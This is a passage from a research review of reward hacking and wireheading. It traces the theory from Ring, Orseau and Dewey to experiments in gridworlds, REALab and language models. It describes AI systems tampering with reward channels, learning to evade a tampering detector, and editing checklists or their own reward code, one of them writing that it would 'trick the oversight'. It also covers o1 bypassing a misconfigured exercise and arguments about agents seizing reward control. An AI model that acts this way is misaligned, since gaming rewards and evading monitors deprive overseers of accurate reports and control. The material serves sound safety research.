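A bicycle that rides away from the goal now loses the bonus it got for riding toward it. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting situation. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonus can speed up learning without affecting which behavior is best. For the same reason, the bonus doesn't prevent wireheading. If bridging the contacts is the best way to earn the original reward, it still is after the designer adds the bonus.

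In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis gave the agent a reward to plan with that was different from the designer's reward, which measures what the designer wants. They tested this on a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. A bird that plans only a few steps ahead can't foresee reaching the next worm, so the designer's reward gives it no reason to leave the corridor. It does better if its own reward also favors places it hasn't visited recently.

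The bird learns its own reward by adjusting it in whatever direction has been increasing the designer's reward. In the experiments, this helped short-sighted birds catch more worms. It did not help a bird that could plan six steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm. Sorg (2011) wrote a dissertation on the subject, *The Optimal Reward Problem*.

The bird plans as if its present reward were permanent, although it will adjust that reward later. This makes it an example of what Everitt and colleagues called an ignorant agent, and it was running six years before they described the type. The method also assumes that the designer's reward is measured correctly. If a fault in the worm counter produced high readings, the method would adjust the bird's reward to favor whatever triggered the fault.

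Other researchers had people supply the reward. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method for training an agent through a person's approval and disapproval. A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's signal and chooses the action with the highest prediction, without adding up later signals. It therefore has no incentive to make future approval easier to get.

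Knox and Stone later ran six experiments on agents with more foresight, summarized in *Reinforcement learning when a human is the one providing the rewards*. People tend to give more praise than criticism, so an agent that cares about future praise may repeat a loop of behavior instead of finishing its task, because finishing would end the praise.

With inverse reinforcement learning, the designer does not have to write a reward function. Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000 search for a reward function under which a demonstrator's behavior would be optimal. Many functions fit, including one that gives 0 for everything, so the method needs another rule for choosing among them. *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014) combined demonstrations with commands in English. Dewey left open how a value learner should turn evidence into weights on utility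 functions, and these methods offer partial answers. In 2016, Sotala listed inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches to Dewey's problem.

Reward design nevertheless remained a minor subject. Practitioners widely regard it as difficult, but Knox and co-authors found only four paragraphs in a standard textbook on how to design a reward when no measure of performance exists yet. In the 2020s, the essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* was still arguing for creating one.

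In most of this research, the agent received rewards exactly as someone had specified or sent them, and the fault was in the specification. Ring, Orseau and Dewey considered what happens when the agent can tamper with the reward before receiving it.

### What the papers cite

The three main papers differ considerably in how much machine learning they cite.

| Paper | Authors' backgrounds | Venue | Works cited |
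|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau | Ring in reinforcement learning, Orseau in the theory of universal agents | Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, August 2011 | 6, none about an experimental learning system |
| Dewey | Risks from advanced AI, at the Singularity Institute | The same conference | 8, with Hutter and a textbook as the only sources on learning |
| Hibbard | Scientific visualization software | *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted April 2012 | 27, including Sutton and Barto's reinforcement-learning textbook and several algorithms for learning models |

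Ring and Orseau's reference list gives some support to the view that these authors neglected machine learning. Of the six references, two are to Hutter, two are to their own work, and the others are to Solomonoff's theory of prediction and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They could have found current research at the same conference. The volume that contains their paper also includes one on compressing an agent's observations for reinforcement learning, which Schmidhuber co-wrote and Hibbard cites.

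Welch complained that Dewey's draft never mentioned reinforcement learning. Its abstract fits that complaint, since it describes the designs only as based on AIXI. Tyler replied that AIXI is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning agent. Welch said he and Hutter both understood that, but he couldn't tell from such a short article whether Dewey did.

Welch supported his doubts about planning with the example of a ball thrown into a cluttered room. He argued that no machine small enough to fit in the room can predict where the ball will be 20 seconds later. Tyler thought planning was more practical, because a machine could predict its own future inputs in abstract terms instead of simulating the physics of the room, and it wouldn't have to reconsider its plan at every moment. Later systems gave some support to both views. DQN chose its moves roughly as Welch had expected, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's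 2016 Go program, combined learned judgments with a search through future moves.

After the conference accepted the paper, Dewey had to cut four pages. In the published version he names reinforcement learning and argues against using it for a general AI in the real world, which answers half of Welch's complaint, but he still cites almost none of the field's research.

The Singularity Institute's next treatment of the subject was more dismissive. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) sets aside "today's reinforcement learning agents". In it, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm cite Dewey and Ring and Orseau for the risk of wireheading, and add that such an agent might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. These two reasons are hard to reconcile, because an agent that doesn't model its own hardware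 can stumble on its reward channel but can't plan to seize it the way the agents in the cited papers do. In another footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm cite the same two papers, neither of which had examined a learner that existed at the time, for the argument that reinforcement learners can't have goals about the state of the world.

Ring's background and the papers' mathematics are evidence that the work engaged with machine learning. Ring's 1994 doctoral thesis was about continual learning, in which reinforcement-learning agents keep building new skills on old ones. Ring knew the experimental work but wrote a ten-page theoretical paper that required little of it. The universal agent's rule is a version of the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the rule uses whole histories in place of situations.

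Hibbard engaged with practice the most. He recommends two standard kinds of model, dynamic Bayesian networks and Markov decision processes, and cites methods for learning such models that go back to 1970. His Proposition 1 states that an agent can compute a model-based utility function in finite time if it uses one of these models, accepts an approximately best one, and has a matching algorithm that always halts. He also admits that existing algorithms needed too much computing to build real-world agents this way, and the opening chapter of the first version of his book (Hibbard, 2014) is called "Future AI Will be Different from Current AI". In the same book, he thanks Richard Sutton, one of the textbook's authors, among the people who sent corrections and suggestions.

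Overall, the papers took their definitions from reinforcement learning but very few of its findings. This did little harm to the argument about the delusion box, because agents couldn't tamper with the reward in the field's usual test problems, so those problems provided little relevant evidence. It did more harm to the search for remedies. Dewey proposed that agents learn their utility functions from evidence, but didn't discuss the methods that had been doing this in simple worlds for eleven years.

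### What each result assumes

The formal results rely on five idealizations to different degrees. In the table, "yes" means that the author's argument relies on the idealization.

| Result | Learned world model | Long-range planning | Enough exploration | Reward observed while acting | Unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward maximizer uses the delusion box | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
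| It then protects its own program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent keeps its present goal | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A value learner doesn't steer its evidence | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hibbard's guessing agents leave the box off | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

(For the second and third results, Ring and Orseau replace learning and exploration with an agent that already knows the true environment.)

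The first result doesn't require long-range planning, because the box delivers its reward in the same step that the agent programs it. It doesn't require unlimited computation either, since the agent only has to see that one course of action yields more reward than another. The knowledge-seeker does need unlimited computation, because otherwise its own programs for the box could surprise it.

A learner can discover tampering even without a world model if it explores enough. In 1992, Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning converges to the best achievable values in a finite world, as long as it keeps trying every action in every situation and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. If tampering is one of those actions and yields the most reward, the Q-learner will eventually learn to tamper. However, the theorem assumes unlimited attempts, and a real robot may get far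 too few.

Suppose the cleaning robot has ten possible actions and takes a random one at one step in ten. Bridging the contacts requires five particular actions in a row, none of which it would otherwise take. The chance that it completes the sequence from any given moment is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10}\right)^5 = 10^{-10}$$

At one step per second, the robot would need about 300 years to do this once. Even then, the first success would raise only its estimate for the last of the five actions.

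Training in simulation can remove much of this protection. A thousand simulated robots, each taking a thousand steps per second, would find the sequence in about three hours if the simulation included the contacts. A real Q-learner would also find it sooner if its ordinary work included some of the five actions, or if each of the five brought a little extra reward.

The difference between planners and model-free learners is also less sharp than it looks. In 2019, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks that had no built-in planner on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes into place. The networks came to behave like planners in several ways, such as solving more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving.

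Of the papers' idealizations, the assumption that an agent observes reward while acting fits deployed systems worst. DQN uses the score only to adjust its network during training. After that, the network chooses moves from screen images and no longer needs a reward. If a robot that worked this way bridged its contacts after training, the false reward wouldn't affect its choices. It might still tamper if training had taught it to, but this wouldn't follow from the definition of a reward maximizer, because the trained network doesn't calculate future reward from a signal it is receiving.

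### How the ideas reached machine learning

Orseau and Ring's two 2011 papers won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize, so researchers in their small field noticed them immediately. After discouraging conversations at the conference, Dewey didn't expect to draw many people to the problem.

In his next paper on the subject, "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle", presented at an AAAI symposium in 2014, Dewey argued that designing rewards that produce the desired behavior becomes both more important and more difficult as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous. He had proposed replacing reward in 2011, but now he treated its design as an engineering problem that people in the field could work on.

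The alignment researcher Paul Christiano adopted the term "reward engineering". In Arbital's *Reward engineering*, he connects it to established methods that replace a hard-to-optimize objective with an easier one, defined partly by another learning system. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one program learns to produce samples realistic enough that a second program, which is learning to detect fakes, classifies them as real. Christiano also suggested training a model to predict human judgments and using its predictions when real feedback costs too much.

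Outside the field, DQN served as a concrete example for people writing about AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it to explain how a more capable learner with access to more than a video game might pass its safety tests and only later tamper with its reward sensor.

In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore quotes Karnofsky's example and complains that writers on AI risk rely on reinforcement learning far too much, which is nearly the opposite of Welch's complaint. He argues that psychologists abandoned it as a theory of the mind by the 1960s, that engineers have made it work only on trivial tasks, and that its computing needs grow exponentially. He estimates that learning to cook a meal this way would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster. Loosemore was right that getting from an Atari player to a general agent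 is a big step that needs an argument. But his forecast has held up poorly, since reinforcement learning is now a routine stage in training large language models. Those models first learn a lot about the world by predicting text, so they start reinforcement learning with much of the knowledge that DQN lacked.

The turning point in mainstream machine learning came in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They made reward hacking one of five research problems and treated wireheading as a particularly difficult form of it, citing five works for the term. They also considered the objection that each case of reward hacking is just one designer's mistake, with no general lesson for machine learning, and answered that many cases may share causes that researchers can address.

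Amodei and colleagues also suggested countermeasures, including one for agents that plan. Designers can no longer punish an agent once it has overwritten its reward function, but they could give it a negative reward for planning to overwrite it. This relies on the same foresight that makes the agent dangerous, and it requires access to the agent's plans.

*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Google Research's announcement of Amodei's paper, describes most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and calls for grounding safety concerns in real machine-learning research. Later writers often start from Amodei's paper. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), for instance, dates the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to that paper, which appeared five years after Ring and Orseau's.

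Mainstream researchers also arrived at ideas close to Dewey's. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designed reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer chose it with certain training situations in mind, so it may be a poor guide in new ones, such as terrain the designer never considered. The agent works out which goals could have led a designer to choose that function for those situations, and avoids plans that would go badly under some of them. Unlike a value learner that gathers evidence as it acts, this agent relies mainly on a function the designer wrote before the agent did anything, so it can't bribe or mislead the designer into writing a different one.

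The theory reached machine learning more directly through people than through citations. Veness co-wrote the 2015 DQN paper, as did Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and former doctoral student of Hutter's. Orseau was at DeepMind by June 2016, when he and Armstrong published a paper on agents that people can safely interrupt. Leike was there by June 2017, when he, Christiano and others published a method that learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Everitt listed both DeepMind and the Australian National University as affiliations in a June 2018 paper with Hutter.

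In November 2018, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, including Everitt and Legg, proposed a research program for agents that learn a reward function by interacting with their user and then use reinforcement learning to maximize it. Everitt and colleagues describe their work on tampering as complementary to this program. They ask how to stop an agent from interfering with the reward-learning process even when that process is well designed.

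## Whether trained systems seize their reward channel

The earliest of these tests used a small approximation of AIXI. In a browser program that Aslanides wrote for a 2016 thesis, a planning agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also has a blue tile that alters the agent's sensors, so that every later observation carries a reward of about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it explores normally until the blue tile is within six steps, then abandons its search and goes straight to it.

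The agent had never stepped on the blue tile, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore confirms that a reward maximizer tampers with its sensors once it knows it can, but doesn't show how an agent would learn this. After altering its sensors, the agent stops doing anything useful, because every action yields the same reward. Dewey expected such an agent to defend its reward, but nothing in this maze could take the reward away.

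Aslanides also ran a Q-learner in a similar maze without the blue tile. It took a random action on about one step in twenty. It rarely found even the ordinary dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

### Learners that found the bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds, none larger than 10 by 10 tiles. In each world, the agent receives a reward, and a second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want. The paper, which Orseau co-wrote, describes one of the worlds as a case of the delusion box problem.

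In that world, the agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their tiles. Each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. Walking onto a certain tile puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered to it. The hidden score counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two model-free learners for a million steps each: A2C, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes. Neither had a model to predict what the bucket would do, but the grid was so small that they could easily walk into the bucket by chance, and Rainbow began its training by acting entirely at random. One would expect this result from the convergence theorem for Q-learning when an agent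 can easily discover tampering through exploration.

The result is limited evidence about the agents' goals, because the learners received a higher reward in the bucket and nothing in their training distinguished a tomato that only looked watered from one that was. An agent can't know that the bucket doesn't really water the tomatoes, so one might call the test unfair. Leike and colleagues accept that the algorithms are not at fault, because nobody designed them to handle this problem, but they want agents that would charitably infer what the designers meant.

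Another of the worlds shows reward hacking with the reward channel intact. A boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. Both learners instead went back and forth over the same arrow, earning rewards that were all correct under the designers' rule.

A third world tests self-modification. The agent earns 50 for reaching a piece of gold and can first drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5. After drinking, it takes a random action nine times out of ten, so it needs much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because its update rule estimates the value of each action as if the agent would act perfectly afterward, ignoring the whisky's effect on its later behavior. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent makes the same mistake. When Leike and colleagues switched to Sarsa, which updates using the action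 the agent actually takes next, the agent learned to walk around the flask.

### A reward made of movable blocks

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) next built a three-dimensional world that stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, measured in one direction. The agent reads its reward from the blocks, but it can also push, carry or throw them. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every reading after that.

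In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents in this world. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if a reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
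|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary learner, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The ordinary learner went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The learner with a secure reward had no incentive to touch the blocks, so its 6% roughly measures how often an agent bumps into them by accident. Compared with that baseline, the ordinary learner's 78% is strong evidence that the incentive changes what a neural network learns to do, although the 78% figure varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs.

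The tampering detector was a second neural network that had learned to recognize tampering from labeled examples. It reduced the agent's reward when it detected signs of tampering, and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering passed 0.5. When the researchers tested it on an ordinary learner it hadn't been trained on, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the cutoff in 46% of episodes. Trial and error can explain this apparent cunning, because any movement that escaped the penalty would earn more reward and become more likely.

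The approval agents learn from a simulated supervisor, who rates each action by its long-term consequences. Like TAMER, they ignore later ratings, so they have no reason to travel to the blocks. Uesato and colleagues found that such an agent gathers apples as intended but grabs a block if its route brings it close to one.

Decoupled approval removes this remaining incentive. At each step, the agent independently picks two actions from the same set of probabilities. It performs the first, $a$, and asks for a rating of the second, $k$. If performing $a$ moves a block, the agent reads the true rating of $k$ plus a distortion $c(a)$. A policy-gradient method makes $k$ more or less likely in proportion to that reading. The distortion's average contribution to the update is

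$$E\left[c(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\right] = E\left[c(a)\right] E\left[\nabla \log \pi(k)\right] = 0$$

Here $\pi(k)$ is the probability of picking $k$, and $\nabla$ denotes how that probability changes with the network's parameters. The expectation is a product of two factors because the agent picks $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so increases in some are offset by decreases in others. Moving a block may inflate the rating of whatever the agent asks about, but on average the inflated rating gives no advantage to moving blocks.

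The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. The argument would fail if the agent could raise only the ratings of harmful actions. The experiment also gave the agents an unusually good supervisor, since the ratings came from a network trained on the secure reward. People using the method on a real task would have to judge long-term consequences themselves.

### Language models that edit or assign their scores

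In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied the question in large language models, which can operate a computer through typed commands. They trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, the first by flattering the user. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models went on to alter a checklist to appear more successful, or to edit their own reward function.

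McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the five tasks, with small changes, on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In the fourth task, the model can earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that it appears to have completed research it hasn't done. In the fifth, it can edit the code that calculates its reward. They used the fifth task only for testing.

The researchers compared two ways of collecting training examples. The model had either one attempt at each task or up to five, and in the second case it saw its reward after each failure and had to reflect on how to do better. With both methods, the researchers trained the model to imitate the attempts that earned a high reward. The models trained with reflection edited their reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely. The models trained on single attempts never did, but the researchers stopped two of those three runs before the final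 test because they produced so few successful examples. The comparison between the methods is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that a model with no training on the fifth task sometimes edited its reward function, without being asked to reflect during the test. In one case, the model wrote beforehand that the edit "will trick the oversight into giving me a higher score."

Reflection also had a large effect without any training. In 10,000 single attempts at the fourth task, the original GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist to get a high reward. When it could see its reward and reflect, it did so in 2% of its series of attempts. Three more capable models did so more often, in up to 97% of cases. But reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to edit the reward function in the fifth task.

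In all five tasks, only gaming earns a high reward, so every successful training example is an example of gaming. In ordinary training, such examples would probably be a small minority.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested whether a model would wirehead when it could set its own reward without having to break anything. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model did a task and graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade was the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the control condition, the outside measure set the reward and the model didn't grade itself.

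The analysis starts from a simple result. If an action that gives the maximum reward of 1 is always available, and honest work can yield at most $r$ per step, then taking that action now is worth at least $1 - r$ more than working now. In the selfgrade condition, writing a grade of 1 is such an action. The result resembles Ring and Orseau's first statement, for an agent that is certain it has a delusion box.

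Africa and Ting trained the language models Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The gap between grade and quality was largest when the models summarized news articles in one sentence, averaging about 0.92, compared with 0.20 when they judged whether film reviews were positive. In the selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

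The honest condition serves as a control, because the model answers the same prompts and only the source of the reward differs. The gap for summaries was still about 0.55 in that condition. The grade doesn't affect the reward there, so the gap can't be a way to get more reward, and Africa and Ting attribute it to ordinary overconfidence. The additional gap in the selfgrade condition is evidence that the incentive has an effect. Mistral still answered 75% of simple arithmetic problems correctly in the selfgrade condition, so a model can inflate its grades and still learn something.

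In this experiment, the designers gave the models control of the reward, so the results show how quickly training reinforces inflated grades, but not whether a model would seek out a reward channel it hadn't been given. Africa and Ting also note that larger models might resist inflating their grades, or might do it more subtly.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, translated the 2017 grids, including the tomato task, into text. They gave four language models the grid in letters and symbols, with a list of available moves. The prompts did not describe the goal, the reward or any safety rule, and the models had no training on the grids. Çağatan and Zhao wanted a test that others could repeat, because researchers had found most recent cases of reward hacking after the fact, in leading models that outsiders can't retrain.

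| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the four models received more reward than they had earned by watering, so they must have spent time in the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao consider these large gaps consistent with exploiting the false observations, but they also estimate the maximum visible reward at about 55. A model that had identified the bucket's effect and was maximizing visible reward would have gone there and stayed, whereas GPT-5-mini collected about a quarter of the maximum. Models could have produced similar figures by wandering on and off a tile whose effect had not been explained to them.

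Another of their results shows that good behavior should be interpreted with the same caution. In a grid with an off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a nearly perfect safety score because it let the switch stop it. In its written reasoning, it misidentified the switch as an object to collect and, after the shutdown, inferred that it had picked the object up.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the grids, but not on the tomato task. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth over one arrow tile. Their visible reward reached about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0. Before training, the same models had performed poorly on both measures, with no gap between them, so the training produced the exploit. As in 2017, the models hacked the reward without interfering with the reward channel.

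McKee-Reid and colleagues describe a case outside a laboratory grid, involving OpenAI's model o1. The model had to solve a security exercise that didn't work because its software container was misconfigured. It found that it could reach the program that manages the containers, and used that program to bypass the exercise and get a high score. The route was unintended, but the score still came from the ordinary test.

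### Whether reward becomes the goal

Many of these experiments trained a system with reward, but that doesn't mean the trained system pursues reward. Alex Turner's influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) focuses on this distinction. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Turner expects that training will not usually produce such agents.

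The essay's main example is an AI that learns to put away trash. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and each press updates the AI's network. As the AI works, its network processes information about trash, bins and its own arm, so the updates strengthen the computations that lead to putting trash away. If the AI later worked out how the button functions and considered pressing it, doing so would make it more likely to press again, but nothing in its history would have made that outcome attractive. Turner proposes replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something the agent must want.

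Turner argues that selecting for whatever gets the most reward need not produce a system that wants reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people whose main aim is to pass on their genes. If an AI receives reward exactly when it puts trash away, wanting reward and wanting trash put away lead to the same behavior during training, so training selects equally strongly for both.

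Turner adds that an AI that wants the trash put away has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that pressing would change its values and that less trash would then get put away. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasons the same way. Theory from the same tradition as the delusion box therefore supports Turner's conclusion, provided that training has already given the agent a goal other than reward and the agent understands what pressing would do to it.

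Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, and would kill people first, unless its reward were something like a constant. The disagreement is over whether AIXI resembles anything people will train. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. In the essay, Turner also reports not yet having analyzed how starting from a pretrained language model would change the argument.

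These limits matter because many successful systems plan. A reader of Turner's 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, objected that tree search maximizes reward directly and that systems like AlphaGo combine it with learned judgments. Turner agreed with several of the reader's points, including one about AIXI, but denied that AIXI means anyone has built an architecture of that kind.

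Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the strongest opposing argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an agent that has to use its rewards to work out what people want. It may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has an incentive to interfere with how its reward reaches it.

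For the cleaning robot, one hypothesis is that clean floors are good, and another is that a 1 in the reward memory is good. Both fit every observation as long as the nozzle sensor works. The robot can distinguish them by bridging its contacts for a step, which puts a 1 in memory without cleaning anything. If it then receives the reward, it can rule out the first hypothesis as an explanation of what produces reward.

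A small suspicion is enough to make this experiment worthwhile. Suppose the robot has 100 steps left and earns 0.5 per step by cleaning, for a total of 50. It gives a probability of $p$ to the idea that bridging the contacts will pay 1 per step. Trying takes one step and pays nothing, and if the attempt fails, the robot goes back to cleaning. Its expected total is then

$$99\,p + 49.5\,(1 - p)$$

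This exceeds 50 once $p$ is above about 0.01. The threshold is so low because the robot can test the idea and change course. If a failed attempt broke the sensor, the threshold would be about 0.5.

The argument relies on six assumptions. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a person can, which Cohen takes to include hypotheses about where its reward comes from. The conclusion applies to agents that plan over the long term in an unfamiliar environment. Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid the problem, including agents that plan only a short way ahead and agents that imitate people. In REALab, a small test of short-sightedness using approval agents reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it.

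Cohen has replied to Turner that an agent's deeper reason for pursuing reward makes no difference. An agent playing a video game may care about winning, or may just like high scores. In either case, if it refines its idea of success to match the rewards it observes and then pursues success, it is deliberately maximizing reward.

The reply works for an agent that keeps refining its idea of success in this way, but Turner doubts that training produces one. The AI in the trash example may understand exactly where its reward comes from without this affecting what it wants, just as a person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasurable and still decline it. Cohen and colleagues show what follows if an agent takes its goal from its rewards, and Turner gives a good reason not to assume that every trained agent does. Neither argument establishes how often training will produce agents that do.

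The two sides also agree about what an advanced agent might do more than their conclusions suggest. Turner's essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope that the AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. People would still lose control of the reward channel, even if the agent was protecting its values rather than seeking reward.

### How a learner finds the reward channel

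Turner argues, in part, that a learner gets no reinforcement for something it has never done. Convergence theorems don't change this in practice, because they assume the learner tries every action, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a simple policy-gradient learner. Suppose the cleaning robot tampers with probability $p$ and otherwise cleans, and training adjusts a single number that determines $p$ through the usual S-shaped curve. If tampering pays $R_t$ and cleaning pays $R_c$, the average push toward tampering is proportional to

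$$p\,(1 - p)\,(R_t - R_c)$$

With rewards of 1 and 0.5, this push is 0.045 when $p$ is 0.1, but only about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ when $p$ is $10^{-10}$, which is too small to matter. Until the robot first tampers, its real training contains no such push, however large the reward would have been. A planner compares only the predicted rewards, so its calculation has no factor of $p$.

Turner accepts that a learner that hits the button by accident will become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand what the button does. The 2017 grids and REALab support this part of the argument, since both placed opportunities to tamper where inexperienced learners would come across them, and the learners learned to tamper.

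Some systems may be harder to keep away from their reward channel than others. Kumar and colleagues point out that the chance of an accident depends on how much a single action can do. A robot may need a long sequence of movements to reach its own wiring, but if its actions are instructions to a skilled lower-level controller, one instruction could start the whole sequence. Similarly, a language model that can edit files may need only one command to change a scoring program. Kumar and colleagues also expect more accidents when an agent's job requires it to handle the things that produce its reward. An assistant that learns from its user's ratings has to talk to the user to do its work, which gives it some opportunity to influence the ratings.

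A language model can also come up with a trick by reasoning about it. In the checklist experiment, GPT-4o-mini never found the high-reward edit in single attempts, so ordinary training would have had almost nothing to reinforce. With reflection it sometimes found the edit, and training on successful attempts could then make the behavior more common. This weakens the protection that Turner describes, because the model can produce the first example itself. However, the prompt included the model's reward and a request to do better, which gave it a reason to think about reward that ordinary training might not.

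Prior knowledge can also prevent exploration. Çağatan and Zhao's models could read the grid from the start and headed for the nearest source of reward, so they never tried a full lap of the boat race. In another grid, telling the models to consider unexplored areas delayed their unsafe shortcut but didn't prevent it. The same narrow exploration could keep a model from finding a hidden reward channel or keep it using an obvious one.

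### Plans, habits and ambiguous cases

An agent that plans to tamper with its reward channel can make the same movements as one that tampers out of habit. Evidence for planning would be tampering that the agent had never practiced, or tampering that changed appropriately as soon as the agent learned that it would no longer increase its reward. A habit should depend on earlier reinforcement and may persist after it stops being useful.

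| Case | What the agent interfered with | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The maze agent heads for the blue tile | Its sensors | Planning toward reward |
| A2C and Rainbow use the bucket | Their observations | Habit from training |
| Learners go back and forth in the boat race | Nothing | Habit from training |
| The ordinary REALab learner carries the blocks | Its stored reward | Habit from training |
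| Small language models inflate their grades | A grade they were allowed to set | Habit, with some earlier overconfidence |
| Models edit the checklist after reflecting | The record behind their score | Planning toward a score the prompt drew attention to |
| GPT-4o-mini edits its reward function | The reward calculation | Unclear |
| GPT-5-mini enters the bucket | Its observations | Unclear |

The REALab learner comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, at least in the world it trained in, where it passed up the apples for blocks that gave it a higher reading. Turner's definition doesn't require the agent to have an internal representation of reward, so a habit can satisfy it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would look for its reward if it were stored in some other object, as an agent that wanted reward would, or go on carrying blocks because that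 was what it had learned to do.

GPT-4o-mini's edits to its reward function are the most interesting of the unclear cases. The model had never trained on that task, and its written reasoning connected the edit to a higher score, as one would expect from a planner. But it had just trained on examples in which it flattered users and falsified checklists, all of which had earned a high reward. It may have learned a general habit of changing any file that prevents a good result. A model can also write a plausible reason for an action that had a different cause. The edits were too rare to show whether the model would have stopped making them if they no longer raised its score.

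The evidence for planning is weaker when GPT-5-mini enters the bucket tile, because the prompts never described the reward. The model had not been trained on the grids either, so it could not have formed a habit there. It might have guessed from the layout that the tile was useful, or simply walked into it.

A small change to Africa and Ting's design could separate some of these explanations. They compared models after training, when reinforcement had already had its effect. If a model gave itself higher grades before that training, when a prompt told it that the grade would be its reward, the experiment's reinforcement of inflated grades could not be the cause.
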